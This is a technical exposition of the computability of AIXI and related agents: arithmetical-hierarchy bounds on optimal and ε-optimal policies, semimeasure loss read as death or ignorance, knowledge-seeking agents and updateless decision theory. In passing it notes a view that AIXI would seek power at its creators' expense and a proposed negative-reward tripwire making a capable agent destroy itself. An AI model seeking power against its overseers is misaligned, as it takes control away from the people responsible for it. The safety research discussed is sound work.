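Suppose actions α and β both have value 0.5. At stage s, an algorithm estimates the value of α as 0.5 + (−1)^s/s and that of β as 0.5 − (−1)^s/s. Both estimates converge to 0.5, but the action with the higher estimate changes at every stage, so an agent that always switches to that action never settles on one. Either action would do, but an algorithm may never be able to confirm that they are tied.

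Leike and Hutter prove an upper bound by fixing an order of preference among the actions. The policy chooses a if its value is greater than that of every earlier action in the order and at least that of every later one. For limit computable values, the first condition is Σ₂ and the second is Π₂. An algorithm with a halting oracle could approximate the answers to both, so the policy is Δ₃, one level above the values. In the same way, any Δₙ value function has a Δₙ₊₁ optimal policy.

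If the agent knows the environment and the values are computable, some optimal policy is therefore limit computable, but there may be no computable optimal policy. For example, an environment could first show the agent a random program number i, encoded as i ones and a zero, and then have it choose α or β. The environment runs program i on input i. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it chose α and the program halts with output 0, or if it chose β and the program halts with output 1. This reward arrives t steps after the choice, where t is the number of steps the program ran for, and all other rewards are 0.

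With discount factors of 2^(−t), every value here is computable, because a program that halts late adds very little to it. Suppose some program computed an optimal policy. We could write a program d that, for any input i, outputs 1 if the policy chooses α after seeing i and 0 if it chooses β. After the agent sees d, only the action that the policy doesn't choose gives any reward, so the policy isn't optimal.

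### Accepting a small loss

After every history, an ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of the best attainable. Computing such a policy doesn't require recognising ties between actions. An algorithm can use a tolerance δ and keep its current choice until another action's estimate is more than δ higher, then switch to the action with the highest estimate.

Once every estimate is within δ/4 of the true value, each switch increases the true value of the chosen action by at least δ/2. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the switching eventually stops, and the final choice is at most δ worse than the best action. So the algorithm's recommendation converges whenever the value estimates do, and the policy has the same level of computability as the values.

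Small losses at each step can add up, however. Suppose that at every step the agent can either wait and receive nothing or start receiving a reward of 1 per step forever. If the discount factors are proportional to 0.99^t, waiting one step reduces the value by only 0.01. An agent with δ = 0.02 may therefore wait at every step and never receive a reward.

Leike and Hutter's proof has this gap, because it allows a loss of almost ε at every step. The proof can be repaired by shrinking the tolerance over time. If the agent uses δ = ε/2^(k+1) at step k, its losses from step t onwards add up to at most ε/2^t. The theorem is therefore correct, and this total loss tends to 0 as t grows.

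### The levels for different agents

The table gives Leike and Hutter's results. The recursive value counts every reward the agent receives, while the iterative value counts only those in histories that never end. A policy is Σ₁-hard if an algorithm can turn every Σ₁ question into a question about which action the policy takes after some history, and likewise for the other levels.

| Environment | Value | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
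|---|---|---|---|
| Known, never ends | Either | Δ₂ | Computable |
| Any semicomputable | Recursive | Δ₃, can be Π₂-hard | Δ₂, can be Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI's mixture | Recursive | Δ₃, can be Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, can be Σ₁-hard |
| Any semicomputable | Iterative | Δ₄, can be Σ₃-hard | Δ₃, can be Π₂-hard |
| AIXI's mixture | Iterative | Δ₄, can be Π₂-hard | Δ₃, can be Π₂-hard |

The upper bounds for the policies are all Δ levels because there are finitely many actions. If an algorithm can confirm which action a policy takes, it can also rule out any other action by waiting for that confirmation.

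If the environment is known and is a true probability measure, and the discounting is computable, then the values of actions are computable. An agent can approximate these values closely enough to find an action that is optimal to within its tolerance. It needs to compute a limit only if the action must be exactly optimal.

In a semicomputable environment, the recursive values are only limit computable, and choosing an exactly optimal action is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. To show that this choice can be Π₂-hard, Leike and Hutter use an environment with a hidden number i. The agent sees a program number n and then chooses action α or β. Action β gives reward 1 forever. Action α does the same if program n halts on input i, and otherwise the environment ends. Since every i has positive probability, α is as good as β only if program n halts on every input. A policy that prefers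 α in ties therefore chooses α exactly when program n computes a total function. The tie-breaking rule matters here, because a policy that prefers β in ties can always choose β.

The same upper bounds apply to AIXI's mixture ξ. The lower bound for exact AIXI is weaker because the other environments in the mixture usually break such ties.

The iterative values are Π₂-computable and may not be limit computable, which raises each upper bound by one level. The Σ₃-hard case also has a hidden number i. Action α gives no reward, and β gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as a sequence of searches that depends on i keeps succeeding. The iterative value counts only histories that never end, so β has positive value exactly when there is an i for which every search succeeds. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the iterative rows match the recursive ones if the agent has a fixed finite lifetime.

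### The adversarial environment

No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. To prove this, suppose that a program computes an optimal policy π for AIXI. We can then build an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. It pays 0 as long as the agent does what π would do. At the first deviation it pays 1, and it goes on paying 1 forever. Since π is computable, so is μ, and μ has some weight w > 0 in the mixture ξ. The contradiction arises as follows:

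1. Let π act in μ. It receives 0 at every step. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, so the value that ξ assigns to continuing with π tends to 0. By assumption π is optimal, so the best attainable value tends to 0 as well.
2. At every step, μ has predicted all the agent's perceptions with certainty, so its posterior weight is at least w. If μ is the true environment, deviating now yields a reward of 1 forever. Deviating is therefore worth at least w.
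3. At some step the best attainable value falls below w, although deviating is worth at least w.

This proof leaves open whether a computable policy could be ε-optimal, because w may be far smaller than ε. A variant of the environment rules that out. Given any computable policy π, let μ′ give reward 1 at every step where the agent's action differs from π's and 0 otherwise. Let w′ be the weight of μ′ in ξ, and choose a small δ > 0. After any history, let H be a number of steps such that the rewards beyond the next H steps carry at most a fraction δ of the remaining discount.

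There must be a history consistent with μ′ after which ξ assigns probability at least 1 − δ to what μ′ produces over the next H steps, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, we could repeatedly extend any such history with actions for which this probability is below 1 − δ. After n extensions, ξ would assign the whole history a probability below (1 − δ)^n. But ξ assigns every history that μ′ produces a probability of at least w′, so this is impossible once (1 − δ)^n ≤ w′.

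After that history, following π is worth at most 2δ, and always doing the opposite is worth at least (1 − δ)². By making δ small, we can bring the loss from following π as close to 1 as we like. So if the agent never stops caring about future rewards, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI for any ε < 1, under any universal prior. π might never bring about this history, but an ε-optimal policy has to do well after every history.

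### The halting-coded environment

Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result about approximate agents, but only for a specially chosen prior. Under this prior, any sufficiently good policy decides the halting problem.

They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent has seen i ones followed by a zero. The next action then determines everything that follows:

- Action α pays 1/2 forever.
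- Action β pays 1 forever if program i halts. If program i never halts, the environment ends.

An algorithm can approximate ν's probabilities from below. It starts with a probability of 0 for the rewards after β and raises it if program i halts. The new prior is

ξ′ = (1/2) · ν + (1/8) · ξ.

It is universal, because ξ already contains every environment. If program i halts, the ν part contributes 1/2 to the value of β and 1/4 to the value of α. The ξ part can favour α by at most 1/8, so β is better by at least

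1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

If program i never halts, the ν part contributes 1/4 to α and nothing to β, so α is better by at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

The difference is in fact larger, because the weights must sum to 1 after we condition on the history. Both parts give the history the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1 and become 4/5 and 1/5. The same calculation then gives a difference of at least 1/5.

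A policy within 1/9 of optimal loses less than 1/8, so it must choose β if program i halts and α if it doesn't. We could therefore find out whether program 17 halts by writing down a history with 17 ones and a zero and looking up the policy's next action.

For the iterative value, a small change to the environment raises the difficulty by one level. After action β, the environment gives a reward of 1 at each step, but it produces the next perception only when program i has halted on the next input. The rewards after β then count only if program i halts on every input. A policy within 1/9 of optimal decides whether each program halts on every input, which is a Π₂ question, so the policy can't even be limit computable.

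### Which bounds depend on the prior

According to Leike, the proof that exact AIXI is uncomputable works for every universal machine, but the proofs of Σ₁-hardness and Π₂-hardness for AIXI rely on one specially built mixture. The extension above to ε-optimal policies also works for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the hardness results hold for all universal machines.

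Leike and Hutter state in the abstract of their journal article that AIXI is not limit computable. For the recursive value, their theorems show only that AIXI can be Σ₁-hard, which doesn't rule out limit computability because a limit computable policy can also be Σ₁-hard. Whether the abstract's claim is true depends on ties between actions. If a universal prior produced only finitely many ties, some optimal policy would be limit computable, since an algorithm could store an action for each tied history and choose the action with the highest current estimate everywhere else.

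Some universal priors produce infinitely many ties. Any universal prior can be turned into one that does by moving half of each environment's weight to a copy in which α and β swap their effects at the step after the agent first sees a zero. The two actions are then exactly tied at that step in every history. This also answers Leike and Hutter's open question of whether iterative AIXI can have infinitely many ties under some universal prior.

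We can add to such a prior an environment that makes the ties matter. Let A and B be Σ₂ properties such that no number has both. A number n has A if there is an i such that a checkable condition on n, i and k holds for all k, and similarly for B. The environment again has a hidden number i, and the agent sees n. Action α gives reward 1 forever if some k violates the condition for A, and otherwise the environment ends. Action β does the same for B. So α has value 1 if n lacks A and less than 1 if n has it, and likewise for β and B. Since no number has both properties, an optimal policy must choose β for every n with A and α for every n with B.

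Let A be the property that program n, with access to a halting oracle, halts on its own number with output 1, and let B be the same with output 0. A halting oracle is enough to compute any limit computable policy, so the earlier argument about program d again shows that no such policy always chooses correctly. The rest of the prior is symmetric between α and β at this step, so it can't reverse the preference. AIXI therefore isn't limit computable under this prior, however it breaks ties.

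### Limit computability as a standard for ideal agents

Leike and Hutter require limit computability because they want a model of a perfect agent to guide practical research, and Leike calls an agent useless if an ordinary Turing machine can't approximate it. Exact AIXI is not always limit computable, but with the recursive value this is only because of ties between actions, and choosing the wrong tied action loses no value. Limit computability is therefore a more informative requirement for ε-optimal policies. AIXI has limit computable ε-optimal policies with the recursive value, but under some priors it has none with the iterative value.

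Leike and Hutter also construct a limit computable version of BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that follows AIXI's policy except when it expects to learn enough by exploring. With suitable discounting, the agent's average shortfall from the best attainable value tends to 0 in every computable environment. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may explore too little.

For an agent that passes the test, there is an anytime algorithm whose recommendation after any given history eventually stays within the tolerance. No algorithm can compute how long this takes for every history, because under the prior ξ′ a computable bound on the time would let us decide the halting problem. Suppose the agent's observations encode a program that simulates the longest-running five-state Turing machine. The algorithm may recommend α until it has simulated all 47,176,870 steps, then switch to β. No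 physical computer could finish simulating the six-state record holder, so the agent would keep getting 1/2 per step when it could get 1.

Extra computing time may also make the recommendation worse for a while, because the value estimates can rise or fall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that performance on a universal measure of intelligence improves in principle with more compute and data, given the right algorithms. Limit computability alone does not guarantee this improvement. An algorithm could recommend the best action after a minute, a bad one after a day, and the best one again only after a century.

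An agent also has to act by some deadline. If it computes a time limit from its history, runs the algorithm for that long and takes the recommended action, its policy is computable. By the argument about μ′, this policy loses almost everything it could have gained after some histories. The agent may never encounter one of these histories, but limit computability does not guarantee that it won't.

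Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a related problem for prediction. Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies are in tension, because the computable approximations do not always converge with one another.

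For actions, the first reply can fail even if the agent has the exact values, because it never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Leike constructs universal priors that make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can then keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

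## Utility functions on histories that are not reward sums

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's discounted sum of rewards with a general utility function u on whole histories of actions and perceptions. They do this partly for safety. In their view, AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, so Wyeth and Hutter want a model whose goals someone can specify directly.

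For example, an agent might get utility 2^(−t) from a picture it sees at step t, but only if it has never seen that picture before. Assigning each picture a fixed reward can't produce this utility, because a picture's value depends on what the agent saw earlier.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a history that ends after finitely many steps. If utility is a sum of rewards, we can add up those the agent received before the end. A utility function on infinite histories is undefined on finite ones, so we have to decide how to interpret the probability that these hypotheses don't assign to any continuation.

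### Death and ignorance

Fix a policy and an environment, and let ν(h) be the probability that the history begins with h. The semimeasure loss at h is

L(h) = ν(h) − the sum of ν(h′) over all histories h′ that extend h by one step.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability measure P on the set of finite and infinite histories matches ν and gives each finite history h the probability L(h). P assigns the remaining probability to the infinite histories.

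Under the death reading, L(h) is the chance that the agent's history really ends after h. We then have to choose a utility u(h) for every finite history, and the value of the policy is

the sum of L(h) · u(h) over all finite h, plus the integral of u over infinite histories with respect to P.

This works like the default d for programs without an output, except that each finite history can have its own default. If u(h) is the discounted sum of the rewards in h, we get AIXI's recursive value, apart from the division by Γ₁.

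Under the ignorance reading, the history goes on after h, but ν doesn't predict how. Let worst(h) be the greatest lower bound of the utilities of all infinite continuations of h. The value of the policy is then

the sum of L(h) · worst(h) over all finite h, plus the same integral as before.

This is the Choquet integral of u, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a non-negative u, the usual definition is

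the integral of ν(u ≥ b) over all b from 0 to ∞.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability guaranteed to go to histories with utility at least b. It includes L(h) only if every continuation of h has utility at least b.

Suppose a hypothesis predicts that the first symbol is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.3, and predicts nothing with probability 0.1. Utility is 10 if the first symbol is 1 and 4 if it is 0. Every continuation is worth at least 4, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 4. It is 0.6 for b between 4 and 10, and 0 above 10. The Choquet integral is therefore 4 · 1 + 6 · 0.6 = 7.6. Assigning the missing 0.1 to the worse symbol gives the same value, 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 4 = 7.6. If the missing 0.1 is instead read as death, with a utility of 0 for the empty history, the value is 7.2.

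A third way to write the Choquet integral uses the set of probability measures that give every event at least the probability ν gives it. For bounded u, the integral is the lowest expected utility under any measure in this set, so an agent that maximises it follows a max-min rule.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the death interpretation with an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent chooses action 2, with probability 1/2 no perception arrives and the history ends. The discount factor at time t is 2^(−t).

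The safe policy always chooses action 1 and has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The risky policy always chooses action 2, so it receives the t-th reward with probability 2^(−t). Under the death reading its value is

the sum of 2^(−t) · 2 · 2^(−t) over all t ≥ 1 = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe policy is therefore better. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a higher value than this, and we can work out how much higher. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. The history stops at step k with probability 2^(−k), and from then on the worst continuation adds 2^(−k) + 2^(−k−1) + … = 2^(−k+1). These continuations contribute

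the sum of 2^(−k) · 2^(−k+1) over all k ≥ 1 = 2/3,

which brings the risky policy to 4/3. It now beats the safe policy.

More generally, if the lowest possible reward is m, the risky policy has value (2/3) · (1 + m) under the ignorance reading and is better than the safe policy whenever m is above 1/2. If we add 0 to the set of possible rewards, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. The value depends on both the hypothesis and which perceptions we count as possible.

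We could also normalise the environment so that the risky policy never loses a reward. The table compares the three treatments with the original rewards and with 1 subtracted from every reward.

| Missing probability | Safe, rewards 1 and 2 | Risky, rewards 1 and 2 | Safe, rewards 0 and 1 | Risky, rewards 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
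| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the ranking only under the death reading, because the utility of having no further rewards stays at 0. Under the other two readings, both values fall by exactly 1. The worst continuation gets worse by the same amount as everything else.

### What AIXI believes about its own death

The interpretation of semimeasure loss as death comes from Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They prove that, for an agent that maximises the recursive value, an environment that can stop is equivalent to one that never stops but can enter a permanent state with reward 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, even if it has no concept of death.

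If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it will choose such an action whenever it can. In the perilous environment, subtracting 3 from each reward gives the safe policy a value of −2 and the risky policy a value of −1/3, because dying soon avoids most of the negative rewards. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

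AIXI doesn't know its environment, and surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Every environment that can stop has a normalised version that never does. If AIXI survives 20 uses of action 2 in the perilous environment, the weight of that environment relative to its normalised version falls by a factor of 2^20, about a million. No observation can raise this ratio, because the agent observes nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the actions it takes, whatever the true chance is.

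AIXI can still believe that other actions are deadly. Suppose one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps sees nothing that distinguishes the deadly environment from its normalised version, so the ratio of their posterior weights does not change.

If loss is a real chance of death, this growing confidence is a serious mistake. Under the ignorance reading, it is ordinary learning, in which a hypothesis that often makes no prediction loses weight to one that makes the same predictions and never stops predicting.

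### Choosing between the readings

In the informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues that semimeasure loss is a poor measure of death. A history is most likely to stop after a prefix with low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print that prefix and then hang. Some simple prefixes may coincide with the agent's destruction, but many others have nothing to do with it. AIXI can also predict its destruction without predicting that the history ends. It might expect blank perceptions from then on and expect its actions to have no effect.

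On this view, AIXI uses its programs as tools for prediction and need not believe that the world is one of them. A program that stops producing output has only stopped being useful for prediction.

The ignorance reading does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to do so. One commenter partly defends the assumption, arguing that an agent can't steer the parts of the world it doesn't understand, so outcomes there will usually be worse than the ones it can optimise.

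Wyeth also gives a technical reason, which applies if worst(h) is computable and doesn't depend on the agent's actions. A short program can then reproduce any simple history and then always print the perception that leads to the worst available continuation, so a universal prior already gives the worst case substantial weight. If the best case is computable, the same argument gives it substantial weight too. The argument is therefore stronger support for a rule that mixes the best and worst cases than for one that considers only the worst.

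Pessimism can also apply to the agent's own actions, because continuations in Wyeth and Hutter's definition include actions as well as perceptions. Suppose utility drops by 1 if the agent ever presses a certain button, and its policy never presses it. The worst continuation after a loss includes a press, so the Choquet integral lowers the policy's value for an action the policy never takes. This makes no difference if utility depends only on perceptions.

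Normalisation treats the missing probability as unassigned without assuming the worst. One advantage, which Wyeth mentions, is that when an adversary controls part of a sequence, the normalised universal prior can learn to predict selected bits that the unnormalised one can't. The drawback is that normalised M is not lower semicomputable, whereas the Choquet integral preserves lower semicomputability.

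### Approximating the value from below

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if u is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and ν is lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value is lower semicomputable, both for a fixed policy and for the best policy. Their proof approximates u from below with a sequence of simpler utilities. The result also follows from rewriting the value as a sum of gains.

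As a history grows, fewer continuations remain, so worst(h) can only rise or stay the same. Let h⁻ be h without its last step. The Choquet value equals

worst(empty history) + the sum of ν(h) · [worst(h) − worst(h⁻)] over all non-empty h.

If a history stops at h, the gains up to that point add up to worst(h). Along an infinite history, worst(h) converges to u, because the lower bounds of a lower semicomputable utility converge to it. In the perilous environment, the empty history has a worst case of 1. A reward of 2 at step t is a gain of 2^(−t) over the worst case and has probability 2^(−t), so the risky policy has value 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, as before.

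If the lowest possible reward is 0, the gain at step k is γₖ · rₖ, and the formula becomes AIXI's recursive value. This explains why the two readings agreed when the rewards were 0 and 1. It also means we can write any such utility as a sum of non-negative amounts, if each amount may depend on the whole history. The agent computes these amounts itself instead of receiving them from the environment.

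An algorithm can approximate the sum from below as follows:

1. If worst(h) is above q, every infinite continuation of h has a finite beginning that proves its utility is above q. By Kőnig's lemma, there is a length N by which all of them have done so. An algorithm can find such an N by checking longer and longer continuations, so worst(h) is lower semicomputable.
2. At any stage, raise the estimates of worst(h) where necessary so that they never fall as a history grows. The gains are then non-negative, and multiplying them by the current lower bounds on ν(h) gives a lower bound on the value.
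3. Use longer histories and better estimates, and keep the highest bound found so far. For the best policy, also take the maximum over the finitely many ways of acting up to the current length.

### Negative rewards

The death reading can break this when rewards are negative. Suppose the possible rewards are −1 and 0. An environment runs program i, and if the program halts, it gives a reward of −1 and then 0 forever. If the program never halts, no perception arrives. With discount factors of 2^(−t), the values are:

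| Program i | Death | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Never halts | 0 | −1 |

Under the death reading, an algorithm must start its estimate at 0 and lower it to −1/2 if program i halts. If the value were lower semicomputable for every i, we could confirm that it is above −1/4 whenever program i never halts, and so decide the halting problem. Under the ignorance reading, the estimate starts at −1 and rises to −1/2 if program i halts.

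With a general utility on finite histories, the factor L(h) causes trouble. It is the difference between two quantities that we can approximate only from below, so its estimates can rise or fall. Wyeth and Hutter's proof avoids this by requiring u(h) = worst(h), but a weaker condition is enough. If the utility of a history never falls when the history continues, and converges to the utility of the infinite history, we can rewrite the death value as a sum of non-negative gains too. In the perilous environment, for example, the rewards of 1 and 2 make u(h) different from worst(h), but the value under the death reading is still lower semicomputable.

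If the utility is computable and continuous on finite and infinite histories, the death value is at least limit computable, even if continuing can be worse than dying. For any chosen margin, there is a length N beyond which no continuation changes the utility by more than that margin. The value is therefore within that margin of a finite sum of limit computable terms.

The advantage of lower semicomputability is thus limited. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, the proof that AIXI has limit computable ε-optimal policies needs only limit computable values. Guaranteed lower bounds help more with AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time that relies on proofs that a policy doesn't overestimate its own value. Wyeth and Hutter note that lower semicomputability can help show that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on how strong the proof system is.

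As with outputs, expected utility is usually no longer lower semicomputable after conditioning on a history, but the agent can rank its actions without dividing by the history's probability. A policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later, except after histories with probability 0 under that policy.

### Continuity and the existence of an optimal policy

Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Their example of what can go wrong without continuity has two actions, 0 and 1, and no discounting. The first time the agent chooses 1, at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t. All other rewards are 0. First choosing 1 at step 10 gives 0.9, and first choosing it at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never chooses 1 gets 0, so no policy attains the supremum of 1.

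The utility isn't continuous at the history in which the agent always chooses 0, because after any finite number of zeros, the possible utilities still include 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1.

If utility is continuous and the sets of actions and perceptions are finite, an optimal policy exists. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. By the argument used to prove Kőnig's lemma, there is a policy π such that, for every n, π agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence for the first n steps. Because utility is continuous, for every ε > 0 there is an n such that the agent's choices after step n can change utility by at most ε. Policies with values arbitrarily close to the supremum agree with π for those n steps, so the value of π is within ε of the supremum. This holds for every ε, so π is optimal. In the example, the same construction produces the policy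 that waits forever, but its value is 0 because the utility isn't continuous.

Under the death reading, continuity has to cover finite histories as well. As a history grows, the utilities of all its finite and infinite continuations must converge to the utility of the infinite history. (Wyeth and Hutter describe this with a topology in which every open set that contains the empty history contains all histories. Taken literally, that would make every continuous utility constant. Treating each finite history as an open set of its own fixes this.)

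The first version of the paper, from December 2025, inferred continuity from lower semicomputability. The example with reward 1 − 1/t shows that this inference is invalid. An algorithm can start with an estimate of 0 and raise it to 1 − 1/t if the first 1 appears at step t. These estimates never fall, and they converge to the utility of every history, so the utility is lower semicomputable but has no optimal policy. The March 2026 revision, which contains the footnote on lower semicontinuity mentioned earlier, assumes continuity separately.

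A slightly different form of the approximation theorem holds without continuity. The sum of gains requires only lower semicontinuity, so the supremum of the values of all policies is still lower semicomputable. In the example, the algorithm's lower bounds would be 0.9, 0.99 and so on, converging to 1. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can act at any step after 1/ε and be within ε of the supremum.

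For an optimal policy to exist, the other half of continuity, upper semicontinuity, is enough, because the argument about agreeing policies still works.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Knowledge-seeking agents, which Laurent Orseau introduced, have no rewards at all. Leike and Hutter analyse two kinds, both with a finite lifetime m. Let e be a string of perceptions from now until step m, and let ξ(e) be its probability under the normalised universal mixture, given the history and the agent's policy. The entropy-seeking agent maximises

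the sum of −ξ(e) · log ξ(e) over all e.

It prefers perceptions that it finds hard to predict. The information-seeking agent maximises how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in:

the sum of w(ν) · ν(e) · log(ν(e)/ξ(e)) over all environments ν and all e,

where w(ν) is the current weight of ν and ν(e) is its probability for e given the history.

Suppose there are two equally likely environments. Action α shows 0 in the first and 1 in the second, while action β shows one of four pictures at random in both. For the next perception, the two agents assign these values in bits:

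| Action | Entropy-seeking | Information-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 1 |
| β | 2 | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent chooses β and learns nothing about its environment. Noise can distract it indefinitely. The information-seeking agent chooses α and learns which environment it is in.

Semimeasure loss can mislead an entropy-seeking agent even without noise, so Leike and Hutter use the normalised mixture. In their example, α shows 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, but each perception arrives with probability only 0.1. Action β shows 0 in both, with probability 0.5. Without normalisation, α is worth

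−2 · 0.05 · log 0.05 ≈ 0.432 bits,

while β is worth −0.5 · log 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The agent chooses β although only α can distinguish the environments. After normalisation, α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0.

Wyeth and Hutter's framework includes agents of this kind. The entropy-seeking value is the expected value of −log ξ(e), a utility that depends on the agent's own prior. With a finite lifetime, this utility depends on finitely many perceptions and is continuous, but it isn't computable. Their theorem on lower semicomputable values doesn't apply directly because, even without normalisation, estimates of ξ(e) rise, so estimates of −log ξ(e) fall.

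Leike and Hutter prove that both values are limit computable. It follows that both agents have limit computable ε-optimal policies and Δ₃ optimal policies, the same upper bounds as for AIXI with the recursive value. The proof uses rules for adding, multiplying, dividing and taking logarithms of limit computable functions. (Wyeth's *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* (2026) introduces a paper with Hutter that studies the computability of functions of real numbers more generally, as groundwork for research on AIXI.)

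These rules cover finite sums, but the information-seeking value sums over infinitely many environments. The dominated convergence argument we used for outputs extends the rules to this case. The logarithm splits into log ν(e) − log ξ(e). Summed over environments, the second part depends only on ξ. In the first part, −ν(e) · log ν(e) lies between 0 and 0.54, so each environment's term is at most 0.54 times its weight in absolute value. The weights have a finite sum, so the argument applies.

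The finite lifetime matters because gains in knowledge are not automatically discounted over time. An agent that watches a fair coin forever gains 1 bit of entropy at every step, for an infinite total. An agent's expected information gain is at most the Shannon entropy of its prior over environments, but that entropy is infinite for weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, as it was for m.

BayesExp, the exploring agent from the previous section, starts exploring when the information-seeking value exceeds a threshold that shrinks to 0 over time, and continues for long enough to cover nearly all of its remaining discount. Leike and Hutter don't know whether the original BayesExp is limit computable, because it uses exactly optimal policies. Their limit computable version uses ε-optimal policies instead. They also leave open whether the Δ₃ bound for exactly optimal knowledge-seeking policies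 can be improved, but expect that it can't.

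## Conditions on utilities defined on the outputs of listed programs

Utility has so far depended on a single output or history, but in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), it can depend on many programs at once. The agent is a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an answer Y. Other programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … call S as a subroutine, so what they do depends on its answer. For each possible Y, the agent assigns credences to the ways the whole list might run if S returns Y, and it returns the answer with the highest expected utility. In the version described in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent first finds the best mapping from all possible inputs to answers, then looks up the answer for its own input.

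Dai's utility function takes execution histories, the complete records of how the programs run, but the earlier results apply more directly to an agent whose utility depends only on the programs' outputs. However, a program that never halts has an execution history but no output, so a utility function on outputs must assign it a default value.

If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what the others do, Dai notes, we can represent them with a weight for each program and a utility for each individual run. These weights and utilities can describe three different situations:

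- **One unknown program.** The agent's world is a single program, and the weights are probabilities.
- **A weighted total.** Every program counts, and the weights say how much the agent cares about each.
- **A known list.** The agent cares about finitely many programs whose code it has, but it doesn't know what they will print.

One of Dai's examples shows that an agent's choice can depend on whether it treats the weights as probabilities. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100, and Dai models the two outcomes as runs of one program, each with weight 1/2. A policy of paying leaves $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, for a weighted total of $5,050, while refusing gives $100. Dai's agent therefore pays even after it sees heads.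 An agent that treats the weights as probabilities and updates on heads discards the other run, compares $0 with $100, and refuses.

### One unknown program

Suppose the agent's world is a single self-delimiting program with prior probability 2^(−length), and the agent assigns utility to the program's output. If we fix everything except S's answer, the program computes a function from answers to outputs. For every total computable function f, some program calls S and prints f of S's answer. The length of that program gives a computable lower bound on the prior probability of f, so de Blanc's theorem applies, with S's answer as the untested input.

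A computable utility must therefore be bounded. The alternatives are the uncomputable growth limits and modified priors discussed earlier.

The utility must also include a default value d for world programs that never halt, because S's answer may determine whether the program halts. Suppose a program prints an output worth −5 if S returns A and runs forever if S returns B. The agent prefers B if d = 0 and A if d = −10.

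The default also determines the side from which the agent can approximate its expected utility, as it did for a prior on single outputs.

### A weighted total over all programs

An agent might instead care about every program, in proportion to 2^(−length). Dai suggests treating the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists, as the default setting for decision theory. If we represent these structures by halting programs and value their outputs, the agent's utility is

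the sum of 2^(−|p|) · u(output of p) over all halting programs p.

This series has the same terms as the one for a single unknown program, so the short proof for the prior m shows that the sum is infinite if u is computable, unbounded and never negative. With a single unknown program, the divergence comes from uncertainty, because an agent that learned which program was its world would know that its utility was finite. Here, the total is infinite even for an agent that knows the output of every program.

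The agent could try to compare its answers by their effects. Programs that S can't influence print the same thing either way, so they cancel, and Dai's agent can ignore them. The programs that remain still make the difference between two answers undefined. Suppose S will return A or B on input X, and let n_k again be the first number with a utility of at least k³. For each k, there are two programs:

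1. The first runs S on X and prints n_k if the answer is A and 0 if it is B.
2. The second does the same with A and B swapped.

Both programs contain the text of S, which has a fixed length, and a description of k, so each has weight at least C/k² for some constant C > 0. Changing the answer from B to A adds at least (C/k²) · (k³ − u(0)) through the first program and subtracts at least (C/k²) · (k³ − u(0)) through the second. Both amounts grow without limit as k increases, so the positive and negative parts of the difference are both infinite.

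Small changes in the answer have the same effect. Let u(n) = n, and suppose the answer is the number of dollars y, from 0 to 100, that the agent will donate. Some programs print y · k³ and others print (100 − y) · k³. For every k, donating $51 instead of $50 adds at least C · k through one program and subtracts at least C · k through another.

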